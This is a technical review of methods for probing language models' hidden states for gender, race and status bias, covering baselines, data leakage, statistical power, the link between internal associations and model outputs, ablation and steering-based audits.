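It's often simpler to train a classifier only on how often each word occurs in the text (a "bag of words") and compare it with the probe. The 2026 workshop study *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* did this for 903 synthetic prompts about decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Every prompt mentioned demographic information, either as an incidental administrative detail or in a way that subtly made it relevant to the decision. Linear probes on hidden states distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the bag of words and 0.71 to 0.72 for sentence embeddings from existing models.

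Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the probe beat chance by 0.43, and word counts alone beat it by 0.32. The remaining 0.11 is a fairer estimate of what the hidden states added. It is fairly convincing because the training and test prompts came from different generators, which makes it harder for a probe to score well by learning one generator's habits. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and leave open whether people would recognise the same distinction as implicit bias.

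Training a probe on shuffled labels is a much weaker check. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe assigned texts to one of ten emotions with these results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the starting lists | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Against the shuffled labels, the layer-11 probe appears to have gained 53 points. Against the word counts, it gained nine.

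The size of this gain can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophantic replies with a classifier based on word counts. The classifier's AUC was 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the probes' on Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 lower on Llama-3.1-8B.

A stricter test uses examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise what capabilities a request requires, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes got all three labels right for 60.45% of these requests, while three text-based classifiers did so for 35.91% to 38.64%. A suitable example for gender would be "The man works as a nurse", because a classifier that relied on the profession would get it wrong.

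On contrast pairs, though, the words "woman" and "man" let a word-count classifier separate the two groups perfectly, so a probe on hidden states can at best equal this baseline. The baseline becomes useful on sentences without a gender marker. Every profession occurs equally often in the female and male fitting sentences, so a word-count classifier fitted on them would not rank a nurse above a mechanic and would score 0.5. If the fitted gender direction does rank them, the association comes from the model. It may already be in the starting lists, as it was in older word embeddings, so the tester should also try a probe on those lists.

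Language directions need an even simpler baseline, because letter counts alone can distinguish Hindi from English. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that subject matter, as well as script and tokenisation, can confound a language probe.

### Keeping related sentences together

Researchers usually test a probe by cross-validation. They divide the texts into, say, five groups called folds, fit the probe on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every fold has been the test fold. If one version of a sentence is in the folds used for fitting and another is in the test fold, the probe's result may depend on recognising a near copy.

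Splitting paired texts at random can raise or lower a probe's measured accuracy. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split gave an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, far below chance. Many test texts had a near copy in the training set with the opposite label, which led the probe to the wrong answer. Keeping both texts of each pair in the same set raised the accuracy to 0.56.

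The same mistake also raised a score in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), where probes had to identify which of two replies a person preferred. In the first version of the paper, a linear probe on the difference between two replies scored 84.5%, and one that judged each reply separately scored 21.75%. Kirin took this gap as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison, but had tested both probes on material derived from their own training pairs. Kirin then split the data by pair and stopped cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. After these changes, the first probe scored 61.5% and the second scored 60.8% when it ranked the same pairs, so the scores no longer supported Kirin's interpretation.

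Leakage isn't always serious. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary folds with folds that kept all variants of a problem together, and the AUCs agreed to within 0.003 in all five models. Hai and Li found that random folds raised the AUC by at most 0.011. Their design gives every context both a female and a male marker, so recognising the context doesn't reveal the label. Ordinary prose isn't balanced this way, but a tester can run both kinds of split with little extra work to see whether the results differ.

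Even if each context stays within one fold, the training and test folds can share marker words. Hai and Li spread eight gender pairs over 340 contexts, so each pair occurs in about 42 contexts and appears in both the training and test folds. A probe could memorize the label of each of the 16 words, such as "aunt" and "uncle", without finding what the words of each gender have in common. Because each hidden state has thousands of numbers, a linear probe could probably learn a random division of those words just as well. A tester can rule out memorization by fitting the direction on seven pairs and testing it on the eighth.

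### Why contrast pairs give a perfect score

Hai and Li tested six open models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute reached an AUC of 1.000, so this result is almost useless for comparing the models.

To see why, consider the separation s between the two groups. With Δ and Σ again as the difference between their centres and the covariance within each,

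s = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

The separation s is the distance between the groups divided by the spread within them. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2), which reaches 0.998 at s = 4. The measured separations ranged from 8.27, for gender in Qwen, to 39.77, for age in the largest GPT-2. The AUC therefore did not reflect this fivefold difference.

Hai and Li recommend comparing models by s instead, but s is easy to overestimate. Random errors in the two averages push them apart, and these errors add up over hundreds of dimensions. In a simulation with 300 texts, 768 dimensions and no real difference between the groups, the direct estimate of s was 3.24. Hai and Li reduce this error by estimating Δ separately on two halves of the data and multiplying the two estimates, which cancels most of the noise and brought the estimate of s down to 0.50.

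### The purity law

Most real text doesn't state anyone's gender. To imitate this, Hai and Li built sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a marker. The rest were their neutral sentences, randomly labeled. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same 24 combinations.

Some of this fall is unavoidable, since no probe can predict a coin toss. The set-up resembles an audit where the tester knows the gender of every writer but most of the texts give no sign of it. Hai and Li calculated how high the AUC can go in this situation. The AUC compares a random text labelled female with one labelled male, which gives three cases, where a is the share of texts with a marker:

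- Both texts have a marker, with probability a². Their average scores are s apart, and the female one wins with probability Φ(s/√2).
- Only one has a marker, with probability 2a(1 − a). Neutral texts lie halfway between the groups, so the distance is s/2 and the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither has a marker, with probability (1 − a)². The result is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the purity law:

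best AUC = a² Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, s is 8.27 and a is 0.3. The three terms are 0.09 × 1.000 = 0.090, 0.42 × 0.998 = 0.419, and 0.49/2 = 0.245, so the best possible AUC is 0.754. An infinite separation would raise it only to 0.755.

The measured AUC was 0.686. Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap to the small sample used to fit the probe, since the law describes the best direction, and 300 texts, only 90 of them with markers, aren't enough to find it exactly. Across nine values of a from low to high, the law's predictions were typically within 0.015 of the measured AUCs, and the average error for any combination was at most 0.048. So a model can separate the genders almost perfectly and still have an AUC of 0.69 in such a test.

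A more flexible probe doesn't solve the problem. If the law's assumptions hold, it limits every kind of classifier, because the neutral sentences contain no information about their labels. In 72 comparisons on real hidden states, a small neural network scored a median of 0.015 below the linear probe, and a nonlinear support vector machine scored 0.068 below it.

The choice of layer matters more when the AUC is below 1.000. Hai and Li scanned every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and BERT-base with 30% of sentences marked. The last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher. In five of the eight combinations the best layer was the first or second, as expected if the probe recognises particular words.

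A probe can learn from rare examples if their labels are correct. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Using many correctly labelled negatives, rather than only as many as the positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The neutral sentences of Hai and Li do harm because half are labelled "female" and half "male" for no reason. A tester who can identify them should leave them out when fitting a gender direction.

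### How many texts a test needs

Even when a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on a finite sample will rarely be exactly 0.5. For n₁ texts with one label and n₂ with the other, the standard deviation of a chance result is

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

This formula holds when the tester fits the probe on one set and tests it on a separate set. Cross-validation adds variation because the folds share training texts. Hai and Li ran their full procedure on pure noise and found that cross-validation increased the standard deviation by 17% to 31%, so they use 1.4σ₀ to leave some margin. An earlier version of their test treated five random divisions of the same data as five independent experiments, and it produced false detections in 22% to 37% of the noise runs instead of the intended 5%.

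Suppose a tester has 100 texts, 50 with each label. Then σ₀ is √(101/30,000), or 0.058, and 1.4σ₀ is 0.081. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the AUC must exceed

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.081 ≈ 0.63

If only 10% of the texts have a marker, the purity law limits the AUC to about 0.595, however far apart the genders are. Even a perfect probe would usually miss the threshold, so the tester can't conclude anything about the model from a failure to detect gender. Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as "underpowered".

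The same formulas give the number of texts that an ideal probe needs for an 80% chance of detection with cross-validation. The table compares Qwen's gender separation of 8.3 with a separation of 2.8:

| Texts with a marker | Best AUC, s = 8.3 | Texts needed | Best AUC, s = 2.8 | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.549 | 1,700 | 0.533 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 450 | 0.566 | 930 |
| 30% | 0.754 | 60 | 0.685 | 120 |

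These numbers are minimums. On simulated data, fitted probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the share of marked texts that the ideal probe needed, which at low shares is equivalent to needing four to six times as many texts. Raising the share of marked texts is usually easier than collecting more texts overall, because doubling that share helps about as much as collecting four times as many texts.

Comparing two probes or two layers requires a different calculation, because the two may differ much less from each other than from chance. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small pilot study to estimate how many texts are needed. Plotting accuracy against the amount of training data also helps. In the emotion study, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320, so a larger set would probably have added little.

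Software errors can produce a false null result too. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the code added the beginning-of-text token twice, and a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored an AUC of 0.534, indistinguishable from chance. Fixing the error changed the chosen layer and the AUC. A tester can catch such errors by running the full procedure on sentences with obvious markers, where the AUC should be close to 1.

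### Paraphrases and confounded training sets

The separation of 2.8 in the table comes from Hai and Li's paraphrased sentences. Paraphrasing reduced the gender separation from 8.3 to 2.8 in Qwen and from 10.4 to 5.3 in the smallest GPT-2. With template sentences, the distance between the genders looks large because the spread within each gender is small, and varied wording increases that spread.

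The change barely affected the AUC. For Qwen it fell from 1.000 to 0.984, close to the 0.977 that the formula predicts. But with 30% of texts marked, the best possible AUC falls from 0.754 to about 0.69, and the table shows that the test needs roughly twice as many texts. The paraphrases may understate the effect of natural wording. Hai and Li rejected most of them for not keeping the exact marker phrase, so the 208 pairs that remained may be closer to the templates than ordinary prose is.

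Hai and Li also trained the probe on sentences resampled so that the gender label correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a personality trait, then tested it on balanced sentences. With 30% of the sentences marked, the AUC fell from 0.699 without the correlation to 0.615 at a correlation of 0.8. Each point came from a single resampling, and a correlation of 0.2 gave a higher AUC than none, so the experiment supports an overall loss but not a precise relationship between correlation and AUC. No loss was visible when every sentence had a marker.

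Even without such a correlation, another concept may interfere with the difference in means and lower its AUC, because that method, unlike logistic regression, doesn't discount unrelated variation. The tester should therefore fit a logistic regression before concluding that the gender signal is weak.

### From markers to stereotypes

All these calculations concern how well a probe detects words like "woman", which isn't evidence of a stereotype. Hai and Li therefore applied the gender probe, fitted only on sentences with markers, to 160 neutral sentences about 16 professions, and checked whether it scored the seven female-dominated professions above the nine male-dominated ones. The AUC was between 0.688 and 0.873 across the six models.

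Qwen had the highest AUC here, although its separation between explicit markers (s) was the lowest of the six models. Even a careful measure of marker detection is therefore a poor substitute for testing stereotypes directly.

The published p-values for this test are at most 0.000024, but they assume the 160 sentences are independent, even though the sentences cover only 16 professions. With professions as the unit of analysis, σ₀ is 0.15 and an AUC would need to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. Qwen (0.873) and BERT (0.818) pass this rough threshold, but the weakest model doesn't. A convincing test would need more professions, because more sentences about the same professions wouldn't help.

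A new probe trained directly on the neutral sentences separated the two sets of professions with an AUC of 1.000 in every model. Hai and Li conclude that the models fully encode occupational stereotypes in a linear form. However, their folds only kept sentences together if they shared both a profession and a template, so the probe could be trained on nurses in one template and tested on nurses in another. It may have memorised which label went with each profession. A control task would check this by giving the 16 professions random labels. If a probe does equally well on those, the perfect score isn't evidence of a stereotype. Another solution would be to keep all sentences about a profession in one fold.

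Stereotypes in neutral text also complicate the purity law, which assumes that such text carries no information about the label. When Hai and Li made neutral labels follow the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as markers became rare, whereas the law predicts a fall towards 0.5. In natural text, where nurses are more often women, a probe may therefore exceed the law's limit by using professions as clues.

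A probe trained on explicit gender markers can be checked against an outside measure of the stereotype. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on users' explicit statements of gender, then compared the probes' output with a survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items on scales such as masculine to feminine. On GPT-OSS, the probe agreed with the survey about which of two items was more feminine for 85.1% of pairs of jobs, 75.8% of pairs of sports and 92.3% of pairs of foods, where guessing would give 50%. In OLMo2-1B, whose training text is public, the gender inferred for each occupation also correlated with the share of women among the people whom that text describes in the occupation (a correlation of 0.795). Neither the survey nor the training text was used to fit the probes, so this agreement is much better evidence of a learned association than a perfect score on "man" and "woman".

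## Whether the internal score predicts what the model says

If a gender probe's scores match survey ratings of which jobs seem feminine, the probe has found an association that the model learned, but that association may not appear in the model's answers. Researchers have compared internal and expressed bias since they were studying word embeddings, and have found anything from no correlation to a strong one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

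### Early comparisons

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the association score that Caliskan and colleagues introduced for word vectors. The score is high when, for example, career words lie closer to male words and family words lie closer to female words. The researchers trained two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and made more and less biased versions of each, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the word vectors afterwards. They then used each version in programs for hate-speech detection and for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. A coreference program is biased if it links "she" to a farmer less reliably than it links "he".

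Embeddings with more biased association scores did not consistently produce more biased programs across tasks, embedding methods and languages (English and Spanish). For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. For English hate speech detection, the score's correlation with the gender gap in recall was positive among versions made by moving the vectors and negative among those made by editing the training text.

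*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. It calculated how much each model's scores varied between groups on three internal measures and on toxicity detection, hate-speech detection and generated text. For gender, the correlations between internal and output measures ranged from −0.32 to 0.54. Two of the three internal measures compare the probabilities that a model gives to words or sentences and don't use hidden states. They are closer to output measures, so the study is weaker evidence about probes than its title suggests.

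### Measuring the same bias on the same texts

The correlations may have been weak because the two measures concerned different biases. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' word lists covered careers, family, science, mathematics and the arts, whereas the coreference test covered specific jobs such as doctor and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and took the words for the association score from the test sentences. For coreference, the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91, up from between −0.22 and 0.11.

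Part of this rise follows from the design. To make embeddings with different amounts of bias, Katô and Miyao also changed the words they manipulated. In the matched condition, they directly altered how closely job words were associated with "he" and "she", and both measures respond to that association. The result shows that these vectors affect coreference, but an embedding with many other differences might not show such a neat relationship. Even when the association score was zero, the coreference program still had an F1 gap of about 0.1.

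Matching the words helped little with hate speech, where the correlations for gender were between −0.14 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech. A hate-speech detector has to interpret a whole tweet, whereas the coreference test involves matching jobs with pronouns, which is almost what the association score measures.

A cleaner test keeps the internal measure fixed and changes only the texts it is computed on. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) did this with classifiers that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The classifiers differed in how their training data had treated gender, and the internal measure was how easily a probe could extract gender from their hidden states. This measure accounted for 57% of the variation in one output bias score when both were computed on the same biographies,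 but 2.5% when the internal measure was computed on sentences from a coreference test.

Cao and colleagues also found that it mattered whether the internal test and the output measure covered the same kind of content. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in an internal association test with non-toxic and toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender, though many other correlations remained statistically insignificant. Hai and Li suggest another possible mismatch, because internal tests usually have a marker in every sentence and most texts in real use have none.

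### The same prompts for both measures

Bouchouchi and colleagues designed their study to remove these mismatches. They tested three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it) and took both measurements from the same neutral prompts. The prompts covered six families of concepts: professions, sports and the four controls (months, languages, diseases and colours).

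The internal measure was each entity's average projection, as in the projection score. For the output measure, the model continued each prompt ten times, giving 60 continuations across the six neutral subjects for each profession or other entity. A larger Llama model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral from explicit cues such as pronouns, with instructions not to infer gender from names or jobs. The output score b, or expressed bias, is the female share of the 60 continuations minus the male share.

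To summarise a whole family, they measured how far its members' scores lie from their average μ:

polarisation = average of |b − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

For example, four jobs with scores of 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8 average 0 and have a polarisation of 0.5. A model that wrote "he" for every job would have a polarisation of 0 because this measure, like the projection score, ignores a lean that all the jobs share.

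Before any further training, nearly all the gendered continuations about nurses and secretaries were female, and those about electricians and butchers were male. In all three models, professions had the highest polarisation, sports came second, and the control families were well below both. The researchers ranked the 14 professions by internal score and by output score, and correlated the two rankings at each layer. In Llama, the correlation for professions was high from the earliest layers. For diseases it was close to zero, as expected when neither measure differs much between diseases.

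Fourteen professions are enough to show that the two measures are related, but not how closely. If the observed rank correlation were 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.94. The list also includes several strong stereotypes at both ends, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. An internal score that only separated the seven most female-associated professions from the seven most male-associated ones, and ordered each group at random, would still have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the output. A test with more professions from the middle of the range, such as editor and veterinarian, would show whether the internal score predicts smaller differences too.

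The correlation is high in the earliest layers, which have done little to combine the word "nurse" with the rest of the sentence. This also suggests that much of the association comes from the word itself rather than from a belief about the friend.

### Training that changes the answers more than the hidden states

The same researchers then trained the models to show less gender bias, using more than 12,000 examples adapted from five bias datasets. They used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Llama, the output score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17, and general test scores stayed about the same. Polarisation fell towards the level of the control families, but it fell less in Mistral.

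The internal association fell only slightly. In Llama, the professions' spread along the gender direction moved closer to that of random directions but stayed above it. The new internal scores still ranked the professions in much the same order as the original model's answers did. They also correlated with the fine-tuned model's answers, which is not very surprising because a rank correlation ignores size. Shrinking every profession's output score to a fifth of its former value would not change it.

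Bouchouchi and colleagues then added an adversarial instruction that invited stereotyped descriptions. Output bias returned to about its original level or exceeded it. This shows that the fine-tuned model still has the associations and can use them, but not that it will use them without such an instruction, because any model that has learned a stereotype can reproduce it on request. The result suggests that the training changed when the model expresses the associations but left them largely in place.

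### Removing the gender direction

To test whether the model uses the gender direction when it writes, Bouchouchi and colleagues ablated the direction by subtracting the part of each hidden state that lies along it, for every token at every layer. For professions in the original Llama model, polarisation fell from 0.44 to 0.08. In the fine-tuned model with the adversarial instruction, it fell from 0.39 to 0.11.

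So the direction helps produce the gendered continuations, but it's less clear that the association with the profession is responsible. The projection can determine the odds of "she" against "he" in the last layers, so removing it there could stop the model from choosing a gendered pronoun for any reason, good or bad. Polarisation would then fall even if the earlier layers still linked nurses with women.

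Two tests would separate these explanations. The first would remove the direction only at the profession's own token, and only in the early and middle layers, to avoid interfering with the choice of pronoun. The second would ablate the direction in sentences such as "My sister is a nurse" and check that the model still writes "she". The published comparison lacks a random direction as a control, although removing one random direction out of 4,096 seems unlikely to reduce polarisation by four fifths.

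### Longer texts

Short continuations are an artificial task, so Bouchouchi and colleagues also had the models write reading texts for English learners and bedtime stories about the same 14 professions. Each task had six wordings, with ten texts per wording.

The reading texts gave similar results to the short continuations. In Llama, fine-tuning lowered polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08, and the adversarial instruction raised it again. After fine-tuning, the model's internal scores still correlated with the original model's answers, but their correlation with the fine-tuned model's answers fell substantially, so for this task the probe was a poor guide to how the fine-tuned model behaved.

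Fine-tuning didn't reduce bias in the stories. The fine-tuned Llama's sample story about a nurse, for example, still had a gentle heroine called Emma. Internal scores and answers remained strongly correlated, and ablation reduced the bias. A tester who relied on short continuations would have concluded that the training worked, but the internal score would have correctly indicated that bias remained. For the reading texts, however, it would have wrongly suggested a problem. The score therefore seems better at identifying associations that could affect some task than at predicting how much bias will appear in a particular one.

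### Comparing versions of one model

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, asked instead whether a change in hidden states after training predicts a change in output bias. They used instruction-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on harmless answers and another on harmful ones, then blended the two copies in different proportions to get seven versions ranging from safe to harmful.

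Training can rearrange the whole activation space, so the hidden states of two versions of a model aren't directly comparable. The researchers therefore described each sentence by its cosine similarity to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences. In these coordinates, they measured whether sentences about a social group lay closer to positive statements, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones. They then subtracted the original model's value to get the shift caused by training.

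The shift correlated significantly with the change in output bias in 15 of 18 combinations of model, training method and benchmark. The strongest correlation was −0.84. The sign is negative because shifts towards the negative statements went with more biased output. The results were weakest for Gemma, where two correlations under LoRA training were only −0.04 and −0.14.

Jeliński and colleagues conclude that the method works for whole versions of a model but can't identify which groups are affected. It may also be partly detecting the amount of training rather than bias. On one benchmark, a simpler measure of how far the hidden states had moved, in any direction, identified Llama versions with increased bias with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the full method. The researchers haven't ruled out that changes in how often the model refuses explain some of the shift. Still, the results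 are good evidence that internal and output measures can change together when training pushes a model hard towards harmful answers.

### Associations that don't reach decisions

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, reached a more negative conclusion about decisions. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background, and collected 8,256 responses from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

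In the association test, the model received a surname and divided 100 points between higher- and lower-status outcomes, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. The models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more points for higher-status outcomes than they gave common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight models. Rare surnames without elite associations didn't have the same effect, so the models weren't simply responding to unusual names.

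In the decision test, the models scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and everything else stayed the same. In five models, the difference between the two scores was statistically equivalent to zero, meaning within 0.1 standard deviations. The results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to classify. Gemini had the largest association, at 62 points, but the difference in its decisions was −0.01 points.

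Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation was 0.07, which makes a strong relationship unlikely in this setting. But nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, which left little variation for any measure to predict. Several models had a strong association yet treated the candidates almost equally, which is more informative than either correlation.

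Abdullah X compares two kinds of model output and doesn't examine hidden states. Its first measure, which it calls "latent association", is the model's answer to a direct request for probabilities. Four of the eight models declined to infer status from any surname when the prompt allowed them to. The study can't show that a projection would have failed to predict the decisions, but it does show that a model can state an association when pressed and not apply it to a decision. A model could easily fail to apply an association found by a probe, too.

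The tasks also differ in how much a stereotype could affect the answer. "My friend is a nurse" gives only the friend's occupation, so the model has to supply a gender if it uses "she" or "he". The surname study provided four kinds of relevant evidence about each candidate. Most prompts also specified how to weigh that evidence, although removing the weights didn't produce a clear advantage for elite surnames either. The study's results may not apply to decisions with little evidence, and its planned checks on repeated runs and English prompts didn't take place.

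### When representing race reduces bias

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which representing a sensitive concept less clearly went with more bias, whereas the studies so far would lead one to expect more bias with a stronger internal association. The paper compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

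Their tests used the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour. The explicit test measured how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit test, the model paired the words itself. Both kinds of test measure outputs. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) points out that "implicit" describes how openly a bias appears, whereas "intrinsic" describes where it is.

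In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced biased answers on the explicit test from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit test, where random pairing would give 50%, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which suggest race but not colour, 38.5% of the aligned model's answers were biased.

To find out how the 8-billion-parameter models interpreted the words, Sun and colleagues copied the hidden state for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. States from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while states from the base model shifted it about equally towards race and colour. The researchers suggest that alignment trained the model to avoid bias when it represents a prompt as being about race, and that this training has no effect when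 it represents the words as colours.

The researchers tested whether the 8-billion-parameter model would make fewer biased pairings if it represented race more strongly. Replacing its hidden states for "black" and "white" with states from a prompt that was clearly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%. Both interventions worked best in the early layers. However, some fine-tuned versions failed to give a clear answer in about 17% of cases on other prompts, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning.

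These interventions are good evidence that awareness of race affects the pairings, but the size of the original bias is harder to interpret. A model that reads "black" as a colour might pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count any association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging the effect on readers, but it doesn't show that the pairing reflects a view about Black people. The proposed explanation is also incomplete, because the smaller model gave biased answers on 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its training against open racial bias was much less effective than the larger model's.

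### What accounts for the different results

The studies correlated different things, which explains some of the apparent conflict:

| Study | Each data point in the correlation | Texts behind the two measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | A version of an embedding | Different |
| Katô and Miyao | A version of an embedding | Matched words |
| Cao and colleagues | A pretrained model | Mostly different |
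| Orgad and Belinkov | A trained classifier | The same, then different |
| Bouchouchi and colleagues | A profession within one model | The same |
| Jeliński and colleagues | A social group in one version of a model | Different |
| Abdullah X | A model, or a surname pair in one model | Different prompts, same surnames |

Internal scores are better at predicting which professions a model will show bias on than which of two models will show more bias. Suppose two models both rank nurse as the most female job and electrician as the most male, internally and in their answers. Internal scores and answers are then highly correlated in each model. But if one model has had training that suppresses gendered answers, it may well have both the stronger internal association and the less biased output. The strong result of Bouchouchi and colleagues is therefore compatible with the weak ones of Cao and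 colleagues. The Bouchouchi result supports using a probe to find the professions where a model is most likely to express bias, but not to choose the less biased of two models.

Bouchouchi and colleagues attribute the earlier weak correlations to mismatched methods, and Orgad and Belinkov's results support this explanation. Shared texts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jeliński and colleagues found strong correlations without them. They compared versions of each model that had a common origin and differed widely in bias, which makes a relationship much easier to detect than among 19 unrelated models.

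The results of ablating gender and strengthening race awareness may also be compatible, because the information plays a different role in each test. In the profession prompts, information about gender supplies the stereotyped content, so removing it leaves the model with less of a stereotype to express. In the word-pairing test, information about race seems to help the model recognise that it should avoid a stereotype. A probe for whether a model represents race at all would therefore measure something different from a probe for whether it associates a racial group with crime, and a low score on the first could mean that the model is less able to recognise when to avoid a stereotype.

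The disagreement about decisions remains open. None of these studies measured both a hidden-state score and a consequential decision, such as whom to hire, on the same prompt. With an open model, a researcher could do this for matched job applications, then steer the hidden states along the gender direction while the model decides to test whether the association affects the outcome.

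## Testing decisions by moving the direction

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use steering to audit a model's decisions. They push the model's hidden states along a gender or race direction and measure how much its decision changes. Auditors usually use a word-swap test instead, changing the applicant's name or stated gender and comparing the answers. In several cases steering changed the decision far more than swapping words did, and it isn't obvious which result an auditor should believe.

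### Sensitivity as a directional derivative

The measure comes from the work of Kim and colleagues on image networks. Let f(h) be the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", as a function of the hidden state h at one layer, and let v be a concept direction. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(h) = lim (ε → 0) [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε = ∇f(h) · v

This is the rate at which the score changes as the hidden state starts to move along v. Kim and colleagues then calculated the share of a class's images with a positive S. If a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the share is 0.8. Even a meaningless set of images produces some direction, so they typically refitted each direction 500 times against different random images and kept a concept only if the resulting shares differed consistently from 0.5. They found that the "female" concept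 was highly relevant to the class "apron" in widely used image networks, although gender was not among the networks' labels.

Their score doesn't depend on the size of S. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that S has no known scale, and that a high value doesn't show how much the direction contributed to the decision. A credit model could change its output a lot when pushed along the gender direction and still treat real applicants alike, if their applications hardly differ along that direction.

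### The steps of the audit

The auditor first states what the model is for and which concepts should affect its decisions. The auditor also chooses a threshold ε for the average sensitivity S̄. A loan decision should satisfy |S̄| ≤ ε for gender, and an admissions decision should satisfy |S̄| ≥ ε for academic qualifications.

Next, the auditor writes the test cases and neutralises explicit markers, for instance by setting an applicant's gender to "unknown". The direction comes from separate texts, through the weighted mean difference. At the layer where that method works best, the auditor changes the hidden state of every token:

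h′ = h − ρ v̂ + λ v, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length one and h₀ is the average hidden state of neutral texts. Subtracting ρ v̂ moves the hidden state to a neutral point, which also removes any gender lean from other details, such as the applicant's job. The auditor then raises λ from −1 (male) to +1 (female) in steps of 0.2, records the output each time, and fits a straight line with slope S̄. If the average probability of a "bad credit" answer is 46% at λ = −1, 41% at 0 and 36% at +1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ.

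A slope matches the derivative only if the output changes roughly linearly, and an average slope can hide differences between applicants. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering effects vary widely between inputs and are often the opposite of what was intended. If steering raised the output by 5 points for half the applicants and lowered it by 5 points for the other half, the average slope would be zero and the model would pass the audit. An auditor should therefore also report the spread of individual slopes.

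Since this audit keeps the size of the effect, it needs a scale for λ. Cyberey and colleagues give v the length

k = | (ρ₉₀ − ρ₁₀) / (s₉₀ − s₁₀) |

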